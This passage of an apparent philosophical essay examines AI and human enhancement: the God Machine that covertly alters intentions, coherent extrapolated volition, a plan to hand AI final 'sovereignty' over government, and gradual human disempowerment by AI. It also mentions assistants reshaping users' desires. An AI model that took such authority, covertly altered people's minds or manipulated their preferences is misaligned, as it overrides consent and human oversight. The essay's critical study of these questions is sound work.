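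A later trial did not find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved while using AI, and showed no clear gain or loss afterwards once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

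The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors over a longer period, but it was not randomised either, and it is too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as the Polish result. The two studies also counted different growths. Together, they do not establish whether doctors lose this skill at all.

Losing a skill would not in itself change what a doctor wants. She could still care just as much about finding cancer but be worse at it. Like Erler and Müller, Sharma and colleagues think only some lost skills matter. They count a loss as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on their values.

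### From changed opinions to changed human nature

A man who changes his mind about basic income has a new opinion, but he probably still values fairness and security. He may only have learned something about how the policy would serve them. If he stopped caring whether other people were poor, his values would have changed. Human nature, which Machery defines as the properties that people tend to have because of how their species evolved, would still be the same. Changing human nature would take much more, such as a widespread loss of the tendency to form close attachments.

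The studies mostly measure changes at the first of these levels. Hackenburg and Velez and their colleagues measured opinions and a small donation, Sharma and colleagues looked for risky patterns in single conversations, and the two medical studies counted growths in the bowel. None of them measured a lasting change in anyone's values or in human nature. They do show that AI can influence people, which it would have to do to shape their preferences, and that users sometimes reward an assistant for taking over their judgment.

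A more direct test would follow people for years. Researchers could randomly give some volunteers an assistant trained to maximise their long-term satisfaction, give others an assistant trained only to answer accurately, and leave a third group without one to show how much people's values change anyway. Before the study and every year during it, they would record what people spent their time and money on, whom they saw, and what they said mattered most. If the first group came to want different things, and still wanted them a year after the researchers took the assistants away, the assistants would have had a lasting effect on their desires as well as their opinions.

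The researchers would also need to find out how the change happened. They could search the first assistant's conversations for strategies that appeared during training, and check whether those strategies predicted who changed. Afterwards they could show participants what the assistant had done and ask whether they approved. Approval would not prove that the influence was legitimate, since Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist, but if participants felt cheated, that would be strong evidence that it was not. The study would have to limit the assistant to harmless topics, perhaps hobbies or music, because it would be unethical to test whether a system can be trained to make people stop loving their families.

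To show that AI had changed human nature, researchers would need to find the same change in many cultures, in a trait that people normally develop everywhere. Children who grow up with AI companions would be the most informative group. Researchers could test whether, as adults, they form weaker attachments to other people than similar adults who grew up without such companions, in countries as different as Japan and Nigeria. Even if they did, the cause might be upbringing and not biology. But whatever the cause, a person who could no longer form close attachments would have lost something that both Leo and Buchanan would want to keep.

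A brain implant could change people more directly, in a way that resembles Bostrom's electrodes. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported treating a woman's severe depression with an implant that detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded by stimulating another region. Her doctors chose the settings. If an AI system instead adjusted such a device to maximise the patient's own mood ratings, doctors could compare those ratings with how well she slept, worked and got on with her friends. If her ratings rose while these got worse, that would be an early sign that the system was changing her to produce higher ratings.

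## Improving people without their agreement

An AI system could change people's desires as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Several philosophers have defended changing people deliberately, with or without their consent, because they think unaltered humans have become too dangerous. Their early proposals involved drugs and genetic treatments, but some later ones assign the task to a machine.

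### The argument for compulsory moral enhancement

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's motives or moral judgment. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for it in a 2008 paper and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They argue roughly that:

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good. A driver can kill a dozen people in a minute, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save a dozen that quickly.
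2. Science keeps increasing the harm that a small group, and perhaps eventually one person, can do.
3. Human moral motives evolved in small groups. People care about family and friends, but much less about strangers or the distant future.
4. Moral education improves these motives far more slowly than science improves weapons.
5. So researchers should look for biological ways to improve people's motives, and people should use them if they are safe.

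They also warned that raising intelligence without improving motives would bring the dangerous weapons sooner.

The second step is more alarming than it sounds. If N people could each build a weapon that destroys civilisation, and each has a probability p of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1% with 1,000 such people and 63% with a million. A treatment that halved everyone's p would cut the 63% risk only to 39%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the treatment would have to make each person a thousand times less likely to use the weapon.

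A treatment would therefore have to be extraordinarily effective and reach nearly everyone, including people who did not want it. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most needed it would be least likely to take it.

No existing drug comes close to reliably making people more moral. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant. It made them less willing to approve of killing one person to save several in imagined cases, and more willing to accept unfair offers of money. Under some moral theories the first change is a decline, and someone who wants people to resist injustice might say the same of the second. Early studies linked the hormone oxytocin to trust, but it did not reliably increase trust in later ones, and in some experiments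 it made people favour their own group.

### Crutchfield on secrecy and Harris on the freedom to fall

In 2019 the American medical ethicist Parker Crutchfield argued that *if* moral enhancement should be compulsory, governments should administer it covertly. He treated it as a public health measure because it would protect whole populations, and he compared secret and open programmes by the values of public health ethics: liberty, utility, equality and autonomy. He concluded that a secret programme does better on all of them. For example, many people would resist an open programme, and officials would have to force them to take part. In a 2020 article about people who ignored public health rules during the pandemic, he suggested the water supply as one possible way to administer the enhancement.

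This reasoning assumes that people are free from an interference if they don't know about it. If officials secretly drugged a woman, she could not object, ask for an exemption or sue them. If the drug made one person in a thousand suicidal, doctors would not know what to look for. Fluoride is a poor precedent, because authorities announce it and voters have sometimes had it removed. Persson and Savulescu's third step also counts against secrecy, because the officials in charge would have the same narrow loyalties as everyone else, and nobody outside the programme could check their work.

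The British philosopher John Harris supports many kinds of enhancement but rejected this one in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that people show no virtue in doing what they cannot help doing. By this reasoning, a shopkeeper who cannot cheat customers deserves no credit for honesty. Harris would rather improve people's behaviour through education and better reasoning, which leave them to work out what is right.

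Persson and Savulescu reply that some people already find cruelty almost unthinkable, and nobody considers them less free. If a drug gave a callous man the concern for others that his sister has always had, he would help people for the same reasons she does. This is a good answer for treatments that strengthen a motive and leave the person to act on it, but it does not cover treatments that stop the person from choosing wrongly. They went on to defend one of those as well.

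### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), they imagine a future society with an immensely powerful computer connected to everyone's brain. It works like this:

1. The machine monitors every person's beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It ignores minor wrongs, such as small lies, and leaves people to run their own lives.
3. If someone forms an intention to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, and would otherwise carry it out, the machine changes the intention.
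4. The person notices nothing and thinks he has changed his mind.

Suppose a man sets out to shoot his business partner, and the machine intervenes as he reaches the door. The partner lives, and the man goes home, perhaps proud of having mastered his temper, although he did not make the decision to turn back.

Most people in this society would never trigger the machine. A woman who looks after her disabled brother out of love would do the same if the machine did not exist, so her kindness is still her own. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point in 1969 with the example of a man who does something for his own reasons while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he hesitates. This answers much of Harris's objection, since virtue does not seem to require being able to commit murder.

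The man at the door is different, because the machine has replaced his decision with its own. Savulescu and Persson accept that it overrides his autonomy, but they think people's wellbeing and basic rights matter more. They are surely right that his freedom to kill matters less than his partner's life. But a machine that jammed the gun would also save his partner, without altering his intention. He would still be angry, and he might later regret what he had tried to do. To justify altering his intention, they would need to show that blocking the act is not enough.

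Robert Sparrow objected in 2014 that the machine threatens the freedom even of people it never acts on. He relies on the idea that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, however kindly they use it, just as a slave is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Whoever controls the machine could lower the threshold at any time, and nobody could organise against the change if the machine classed resistance as a grave wrong.

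The threshold would be hard to set even with good intentions. If the citizens of a slave-owning society had built the machine in 1850, it might have stopped people from helping slaves escape. Today people disagree about whether abortion, euthanasia or slaughtering a pig is gravely wrong. Savulescu and Persson's threshold covers serious harm to any sentient being, so most farmers could cross it.

They also assume that the machine reads intentions perfectly. If a real machine wrongly detected murderous intent in one person in 10,000 each day, it would alter the minds of about 830,000 innocent people daily to prevent some 1,250 murders, roughly the daily number the United Nations counted in 2021.

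The verdict is different for people who agree beforehand. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A man who knows he becomes violent when drunk could likewise connect himself to the God Machine, and its intervention would then carry out his own plan. He should be able to withdraw while sober, and his agreement could not bind his children. But a voluntary machine would not achieve Persson and Savulescu's aim, because someone planning a massacre would not sign up.

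### Coherent extrapolated volition

The God Machine enforces a moral rule that its builders chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of 2004 tries to avoid that by having an AI work out what humanity itself would want. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives Fred box B ignores his request but gives him what he is after. Yudkowsky applies this idea to everyone on Earth. The AI should act on what people would want if they:

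- *knew more*, so that they no longer made mistakes like Fred's;
- *thought faster*, so that they could finish arguments that would otherwise take them years;
- *were more the people they wished they were*, so that a man who hates his own jealousy is not judged by his jealous wishes;
- *had grown up farther together*, so that they had learned from one another and settled some of their disagreements.

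Two further clauses require the AI to act only where these improved wishes converge, and to do the whole calculation in the way people would want it done.

This could justify changes that people now refuse. Nearly everyone today might reject a treatment that abolished grief, even if their extrapolated selves would agree that grief was pointless. Fred's case offers little support for imposing it. The person who hands him box B corrects a mistake about the facts, and Fred will be pleased as soon as he looks inside. The third and fourth clauses can change the values a person judges by, so the people who approve of ending grief may have little in common with the people who would lose it.

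Yudkowsky saw this danger and included several safeguards. The AI has to estimate three things: *spread*, or how uncertain it is about what people would want; *muddle*, or how far their wishes contradict one another; and *distance*, or how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. The higher these are, the less it should do. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one. As a last resort, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could veto but not amend it.

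Distance is the most useful of these. If a grieving widow would be appalled by the treatment even after a patient explanation, the AI should hesitate to impose it. But the designers must decide how much distance is too much, which is the same problem as setting the God Machine's threshold. They also have to trust the AI's prediction, since nobody could check it by observation. Yudkowsky later argued that the proposal was too ambitious for the first very advanced AI.

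### "Three Worlds Collide"

His story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) shows well-meant improvement from the viewpoint of those being improved. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer horribly, and regard this as the foundation of morality. The humans want to stop them by force. Then the humans meet the Super Happies, who have removed pain from their own lives. The Super Happies are as horrified by human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters, and they propose to remove it.

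The Super Happies are neither cruel nor selfish. They offer a compromise in which all three species would change, and the Super Happies themselves would adopt some human and Babyeater values. In one ending, the humans submit to the transformation. In the other, they blow up a star to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of their own people.

Anyone who supports forcing the Babyeaters to stop has to explain why the Super Happies may not force humans to give up pain. Saying that humans refuse is not enough, because the Babyeaters refuse too. The Super Happies also have a fair point about children, who never agreed to a life with pain. A better answer is that the Babyeaters' victims do not want to be eaten, whereas most human children grow up without wishing that someone had redesigned them. That would justify rescuing victims who object and offering relief to anyone who asks,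 but not removing pain from an adult who wants to keep it.

The Super Happies' plan should probably fail by Yudkowsky's measures. The distance is enormous, since the crew are still appalled after the Super Happies explain themselves clearly. But the safeguards would only delay such a change, not rule it out, because an AI might find that extrapolated humans did agree with the Super Happies. It could then impose much the same transformation on people who were as appalled as the crew.

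### Why hypothetical consent is not consent

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, had someone asked, because he did not know its value. If he learned on Tuesday that it was worth far more, his willingness on Monday would not entitle anyone to take it for $100 on Wednesday. Actual consent gives a permission that did not exist before, while a prediction of consent does not, though it may be excellent evidence about a person's interests.

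Medicine does rely on hypothetical consent, but only under narrow conditions. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient if waiting would seriously harm her and they know of no refusal, but they should do only what cannot wait. In a Canadian case, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident, although she carried a card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but in 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him because her actual refusal counted for more than any judgment about what was good for her.

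Such predictions are also often wrong. A 2006 review found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only 68% of the time. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in support of longer lives. In that study, representatives underestimated how unwilling the patients were to accept a shorter life in exchange for better health.

Doctors predict what a patient would choose when they cannot ask her. An AI might make such predictions far better than relatives can, but it could ask a healthy adult before changing them. Hypothetical consent is therefore weakest as a justification for enhancing healthy adults, the cases that transhumanism is about. It is more reasonable for someone with advanced dementia, who will never be able to answer again.

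A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can say that an AI needs some goal from the start, and that people cannot vote on possibilities they have never imagined. That is a good reason to use extrapolation to decide what to offer people. The AI could then tell the widow why it expected her to prefer a life without grief and leave the decision to her.

### Plan A and the handover to AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan for giving AI systems real authority over humanity. It describes a scenario in which governments follow the group's recommendations, called Plan A. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, developers make all AI research public, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The group says it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors think people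 can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the delay would give people time to solve alignment and keep power from being concentrated in a few hands.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the text, explains the handover in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which gives his own views, not the group's. In the plan, developers stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts and use them for roughly ten years to work on alignment and other problems. Once people are "very certain" that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand the AIs what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The US president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire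 them for someone attempting a coup.

This arrangement resembles the God Machine, since it leaves ordinary life alone and steps in to prevent catastrophe. It is less invasive in one important way, because the AI blocks the launch without altering the president's mind. It is less clear how much power people would keep after that. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that by the time of the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but accepted that making AIs wise enough for this may be very difficult.

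Other countries could have only a little influence on Plan A. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" of an agreement between the US and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. Some effects would also be permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that in the epilogue, the wealth people held before advanced AI becomes lasting property rights over resources in space, so decisions made this century would bind everyone born later.

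In October, Alexander defended the larger aim in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, had declined to debate him in public and sent him four arguments instead. Alexander replies that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander contrasts Plan A with a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. He thinks a ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

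The word "childhood" makes refusing superintelligence sound like a child's refusal to grow up. Parents can overrule such a refusal because they have been both children and adults, but nobody has seen what comes after Alexander's civilisational childhood. Alexander himself has also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, as Pinker points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

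### Bostrom on when to take the risk

Bostrom has since considered the timing of superintelligence in light of his view that longer lives are valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure disease and reverse ageing.

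His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33%.

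The 97% figure shows when average life expectancy rises, but a risk that raises it can still be unacceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once. He therefore adds models in which each extra year matters less the more a person has, and in which developers can make AI safer by waiting. In these models, it is often best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for a few months or years. Plan A's ten-year delay is longer than most of his results support, but it also includes a pause for safety work on highly capable systems.

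Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who are already alive. When he posted the paper online, he added that a final judgment would have to weigh other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

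The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about her own body, but the people in charge of a launch would impose its risks on everyone if they judged that the average person would benefit. Bostrom shows that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting for a safer one. He adds in a footnote that people's stated preferences may not match these interests, since a grandmother might want a delay for the sake of her grandchild. The best launch date under his model could therefore be one that most people would vote against.

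### Who has agreed to such a future?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, objects that almost nobody wants this future. Torres writes that roughly 8.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people do not want a superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. The figure is rhetorical, since it includes the people Torres criticises. But the objection does not depend on an exact count, because nobody has asked most of humanity.

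Torres expects supporters to reply that people would agree if they understood what superintelligence could offer, but doubts this is true. Even if it were, it would show only hypothetical consent, and the people concerned are awake and can answer for themselves.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes a similar complaint after talking to AI developers in San Francisco. She finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play, or what democracy would mean afterwards. She quotes a more recent essay in which Alexander says that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was that trustworthy.

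Torres describes the hoped-for superintelligence as one that would transform "those who want to be transformed". If it did only that, each person could refuse an upload or a redesigned brain, and the transformations would meet the usual standard of consent. But handing control to the AI would not meet that standard, because a farmer in Kenya who declined every enhancement would still live under an AI with the final say over war and peace, and nobody could exempt her from the risk of extinction.

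Supporters can answer that forgoing superintelligence also imposes something on people without their agreement. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and most of them did not choose to. A man with terminal cancer might gladly accept a 20% risk for a chance of a cure, and a ban would take away that chance.

The strength of this reply depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. A 20% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to an expected 1.66 billion deaths, or nearly 27 years of deaths at the present rate. If waiting ten years halved the risk to 10%, it would prevent an expected 830 million deaths, while about 620 million people would die during the wait. If waiting only reduced the risk to 15%, it would prevent an expected 415 million deaths, fewer than would occur during the wait. These calculations assume that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths at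 once, which favours an early launch.

The two kinds of death also differ morally. Cancer will kill the man whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, while a failed launch would kill healthy people because someone chose to take the risk. Saving lives does not by itself make it permissible to impose that risk, just as it does not permit the surgeon to take a woman's kidney without asking. The comparison is not exact, since the people exposed to the launch could also benefit from it, and a government that banned a working cure would bear some responsibility for the deaths that followed. The supporters' reply is a good reason to take the harm of delay seriously, but the comparison helps explain why it does not give a developer the right to decide for everyone.

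No policy on superintelligence, including a ban, could get the consent of everyone it affects. People normally settle such matters through public decisions, which the losing side accepts partly because it had a say and can try to change the result later. People could later lift a ban, though too late for those who had died in the meantime. Giving an AI final authority might be impossible to reverse, unless the AI had to give its power back when asked.

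## Competitive pressure to enhance and the law on consent

A government that gave an AI final authority would be deciding for everyone at once. People can also end up changed against their wishes through many separate voluntary choices. A lawyer who would rather not take a drug to work longer hours may take it because her rivals do, and they may be taking it for the same reason.

### The enhancement game

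Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a promotion, and either could take a drug that reduces the need for sleep but has unpleasant side effects. The numbers show how well things turn out for each of them:

| | Ben abstains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana abstains | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| Ana enhances | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben abstains, Ana gets 4 by taking the drug and 3 by refusing it. If Ben takes it, she gets 2 by taking it and 1 by refusing. She does better with the drug whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both take it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has forced or deceived Ana and Ben, yet both would prefer that the drug did not exist.

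The assumed values are −1 for the side effects, +2 for being ahead of a rival, and −2 for being behind. The drug's only benefit is positional, which means that it depends on having more of something than other people have.

Now suppose the treatment instead gives lasting resistance to a dangerous disease. It still costs 1 but is worth 2 to anyone who has it, and being healthier than a colleague brings no extra reward.

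| | Ben abstains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana abstains | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 3, Ben 4 |
| Ana enhances | Ana 4, Ben 3 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

Both still do best by enhancing, but now they end up with 4 each instead of 3, so there is no longer a trap. Ana can also refuse without losing anything she had, and if the disease is infectious, she gains a little from Ben's resistance.

More generally, let *b* be what an enhancement is worth for its own sake, *c* its cost, and *p* what a person gains by being ahead or loses by being behind. Two similar rivals are trapped when:

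b < c < b + p

Many enhancements would have both kinds of benefit. Suppose a memory treatment has *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *p* = 2. Ben is glad that everyone can have it, but Ana strongly objects to altering her brain, so for her *c* is 3. Once Ben has had the treatment, she gets 1 if she refuses and 2 if she gives in. She gives in, though she would have had 3 if neither had enhanced. An enhancement that is good for most people can still put heavy pressure on those who do not want it.

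Unlike Ana and Ben, real rivals can make agreements, and their employer can stop rewarding long hours. In the first game, any penalty greater than 1 for taking the drug would make abstaining the better choice for both.

### Enhancements that go out of date

Ana and Ben's race ends once both are enhanced, but *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" that continues because enhancements keep improving, as phones do. People can replace a phone, but parents can edit or select an embryo only once. Some implants may work well only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood, and surgery to place an implant can leave scar tissue that prevents a newer one from being implanted.

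In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) applies the argument to gene editing. A child conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than one conceived in 2030, but worse than one conceived in 2040. Employers would prefer the newest generation. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others, and Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Parents who had wanted the best for their daughter would know that, by their own standards, a younger baby next door was superior. Unenhanced people would also fall behind.

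Sparrow does not think absolute benefits remove the problem. A woman whose parents gave her an excellent memory for its own sake still has to compete with younger people whose memories are better. In the game's notation, *b* stays the same while her loss from being behind grows with each generation. Longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend more years out of date. Public funding would not solve the problem, because the state would have to update the whole population every few years, and some enhancements cannot be updated. Sparrow concludes that people might reasonably agree to prohibit enhancements of that kind.

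Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* points out in reply that the argument depends on how fast the technology improves. Sparrow agrees, and accepts that slow progress would feel much like ordinary generational change. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. On average, 25-year-olds therefore scored about six points higher than their 45-year-old colleagues' generation had at the same age, yet few people felt obsolete. If each year's embryos were improved by one point more than the previous year's, the gap would be 20 points. Sparrow himself gives a reason to doubt such a pace, since researchers would have to wait years to learn whether an edit had worked in a child.

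An outdated enhancement may also be better than none. Sparrow imagines people who expect to live to 110 resenting others who expect to reach 150. Their resentment might be real, but few of them would rather die at 80. His argument is most convincing for abilities that matter mainly in competition, and for devices that can stop working altogether. He gives the example of someone who never learned to read because an implant gave him direct access to the internet, and then the implant's manufacturer went out of business.

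### Enhancement to suit employers

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), Alexander Thomas, a British critic of transhumanism, argues that in a highly competitive capitalist society the market would largely decide which traits count as improvements. People might believe they were expressing themselves when they were conforming to the market's demands. For example, a nurse on night shifts might choose a drug that reduced her need for sleep, although she would much rather have shorter shifts.

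For years the US Air Force offered pilots dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, to keep them alert on long missions. Pilots signed a form saying that they took it voluntarily, but the form also warned that a pilot who declined might be judged unfit to fly the mission, which could damage a career.

Market pressure does not always work against people's interests. Many people learned to read partly because employers wanted literate workers, and hardly any of them regret it. One way to distinguish the cases is to ask whether a person would still want the enhancement if her job did not depend on it. Most literate people would still want to be able to read, but the nurse would probably stop taking the drug. James Hughes's proposal to make enhancements available to everyone would stop rich people from buying an advantage, but it would not shorten the nurse's shifts.

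### Keeping up with AI

Elon Musk has made the best-known argument that people need enhancement to compete with AI. In 2016 he suggested that people could become like house cats to a far more intelligent AI, and that a direct link between brains and computers might prevent this. When he presented Neuralink's technology in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave humans behind, but that a fast enough interface would let them "go along for the ride".

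Current implants are far from that, and the brain may be too slow for a hybrid ever to match an AI working alone. AI systems would also keep improving even if Ana and Ben both stopped enhancing, so anyone with an implant would be in Sparrow's race against a rival that improves far faster than any human generation.

Implants could spread even if they failed to keep humans level with AI. A trader whose implant made her slightly faster would have an advantage over other traders, giving them a reason to get one too. They might all then accept the risks of brain surgery while AI systems took over most of the trading anyway. Musk's forecast also encourages people to buy a device he sells, and if enough people believed him, they could create the pressure he describes.

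### Selection against human traits

Competition could even remove traits that people value in themselves. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen after people learn to upload their minds to computers and copy the uploads.

In one scenario, uploaded people outsource more and more of their thinking. Someone who can rent a module for arithmetic doesn't need her own, and the same may be true of language and eventually of decisions about her personal life. People who insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, people remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those who spend time on friendship, music or jokes earn less and make fewer copies of themselves.

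Kaj Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In 1967 Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the rest was useless in a dish. Sotala argues that human nature similarly depends on constraints, such as having separate minds and desires that people cannot edit. As technology removes these constraints, people who discard traits they no longer need could outcompete those who keep them.

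The comparison is alarming mainly because RNA reproduces quickly. At 28 years per generation, 74 human generations would take about 2,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice and respond. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom thinks their population could double within days. Both arguments therefore depend heavily on uploading, a technology that may never exist. People also do not try to have as many children as possible. Bostrom replies that this is temporary, because people who want as many descendants as possible would eventually outnumber everyone else.

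A group can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose people who keep their hobbies and friendships increase their wealth by 1% a year, while an equally wealthy group that gives them up increases its wealth by 2%. After 500 years, the first group is about 145 times richer than it was, but owns less than 1% of the two groups' combined wealth. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most resources would go to lives with little value.

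Bostrom thinks the only reliable protection is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise more human ways of living. A single country that tried this would lose ground to rivals that did not. The singleton could be a democratic world government or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. But an authority strong enough to stop competition from changing people might also be able to change them itself. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail. Bostrom is more cautious, saying only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will go well by default.

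### Losing influence without changing

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a form of competition that could begin with much more ordinary technology. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. The mechanism works roughly like this:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people bargaining power even where they cannot vote.
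2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most of this work.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in their roles lose to competitors that replace them.
4. People lose their wages, and strikes lose their force. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.
5. Those who profit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

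The third step has the same structure as Ana and Ben's game. Every company might prefer a world in which people still ran companies, but each does better by handing more decisions to AI. This can happen without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability. People might even grow richer for a time while losing control over where the economy was going. At worst, they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

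This mechanism does not alter anyone's body or mind, so humans could lose their influence even if human nature survived. Enhancement would offer only a limited defence. An enhanced accountant might remain useful for longer, but training her takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI accountant for the price of the computing power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out social conflict. He notes that the feedback in them only makes matters worse and that nobody in them organises effective opposition. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the approach of very advanced AI could provoke major upheaval before the AI arrives.

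This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to use the state to protect their economic position, and companies to use their growing wealth to stop them. Timing may decide the outcome, because workers can win far more by striking while their employer still needs them than they can afterwards.

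### Could enhanced people have higher moral status?

If enhanced people came to dominate, they might believe they mattered more than everyone else. Many people accept painful experiments on rats that they would never allow on humans, because they think persons have a higher moral status than rats. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan considers whether enhancement could create beings who have a higher moral status than present humans in the same way.

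He doubts it because he thinks the status of a person depends on a threshold. Someone counts as a person if she can give reasons for what she does and hold herself and others to account. As with Rawls's circle, having more of this capacity does not raise her status. A saint reasons about morality better than most people and keeps her promises more reliably, but she has no stronger right to life than they do.

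Critics reply that if one threshold of moral status separates rats from persons, there could be another above persons. Beings above it might never be biased in their own favour and almost never fail to do what they think right. To them, human morality might look as unreliable as a dog's does to humans. Buchanan can answer that a human who breaks a promise can still understand why it was wrong, which a dog cannot, so humans and these superior beings would share the capacity that matters. The superior beings would deserve more admiration but not a higher status. This answer is strong if accountability is the basis of moral status, but defenders of a second threshold could dispute that it is.

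Some philosophers would abandon levels of moral status and give equal consideration to the interests of every being that can feel. This might protect ordinary humans less than it seems to. If a lifeboat could hold only one more passenger, equal consideration might favour someone with 500 healthy years ahead over someone with 40, because the first would lose more by dying.

Equal status would not guarantee equal participation either. Sparrow gives the example of a game of bridge, which adults cannot enjoy if they have to include a small child. Enhanced people might similarly exclude others from their companies or institutions while respecting their right to life. The threshold argument would give ordinary people a good case for equal rights, but the more powerful side could still ignore it.

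### Four rules on changing people

Four sets of rules are especially relevant to changes in people's bodies and minds. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, is the main European treaty on consent in medicine. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025) covers devices that read or influence the nervous system. Chile has amended its constitution to protect brain activity. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI.

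| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
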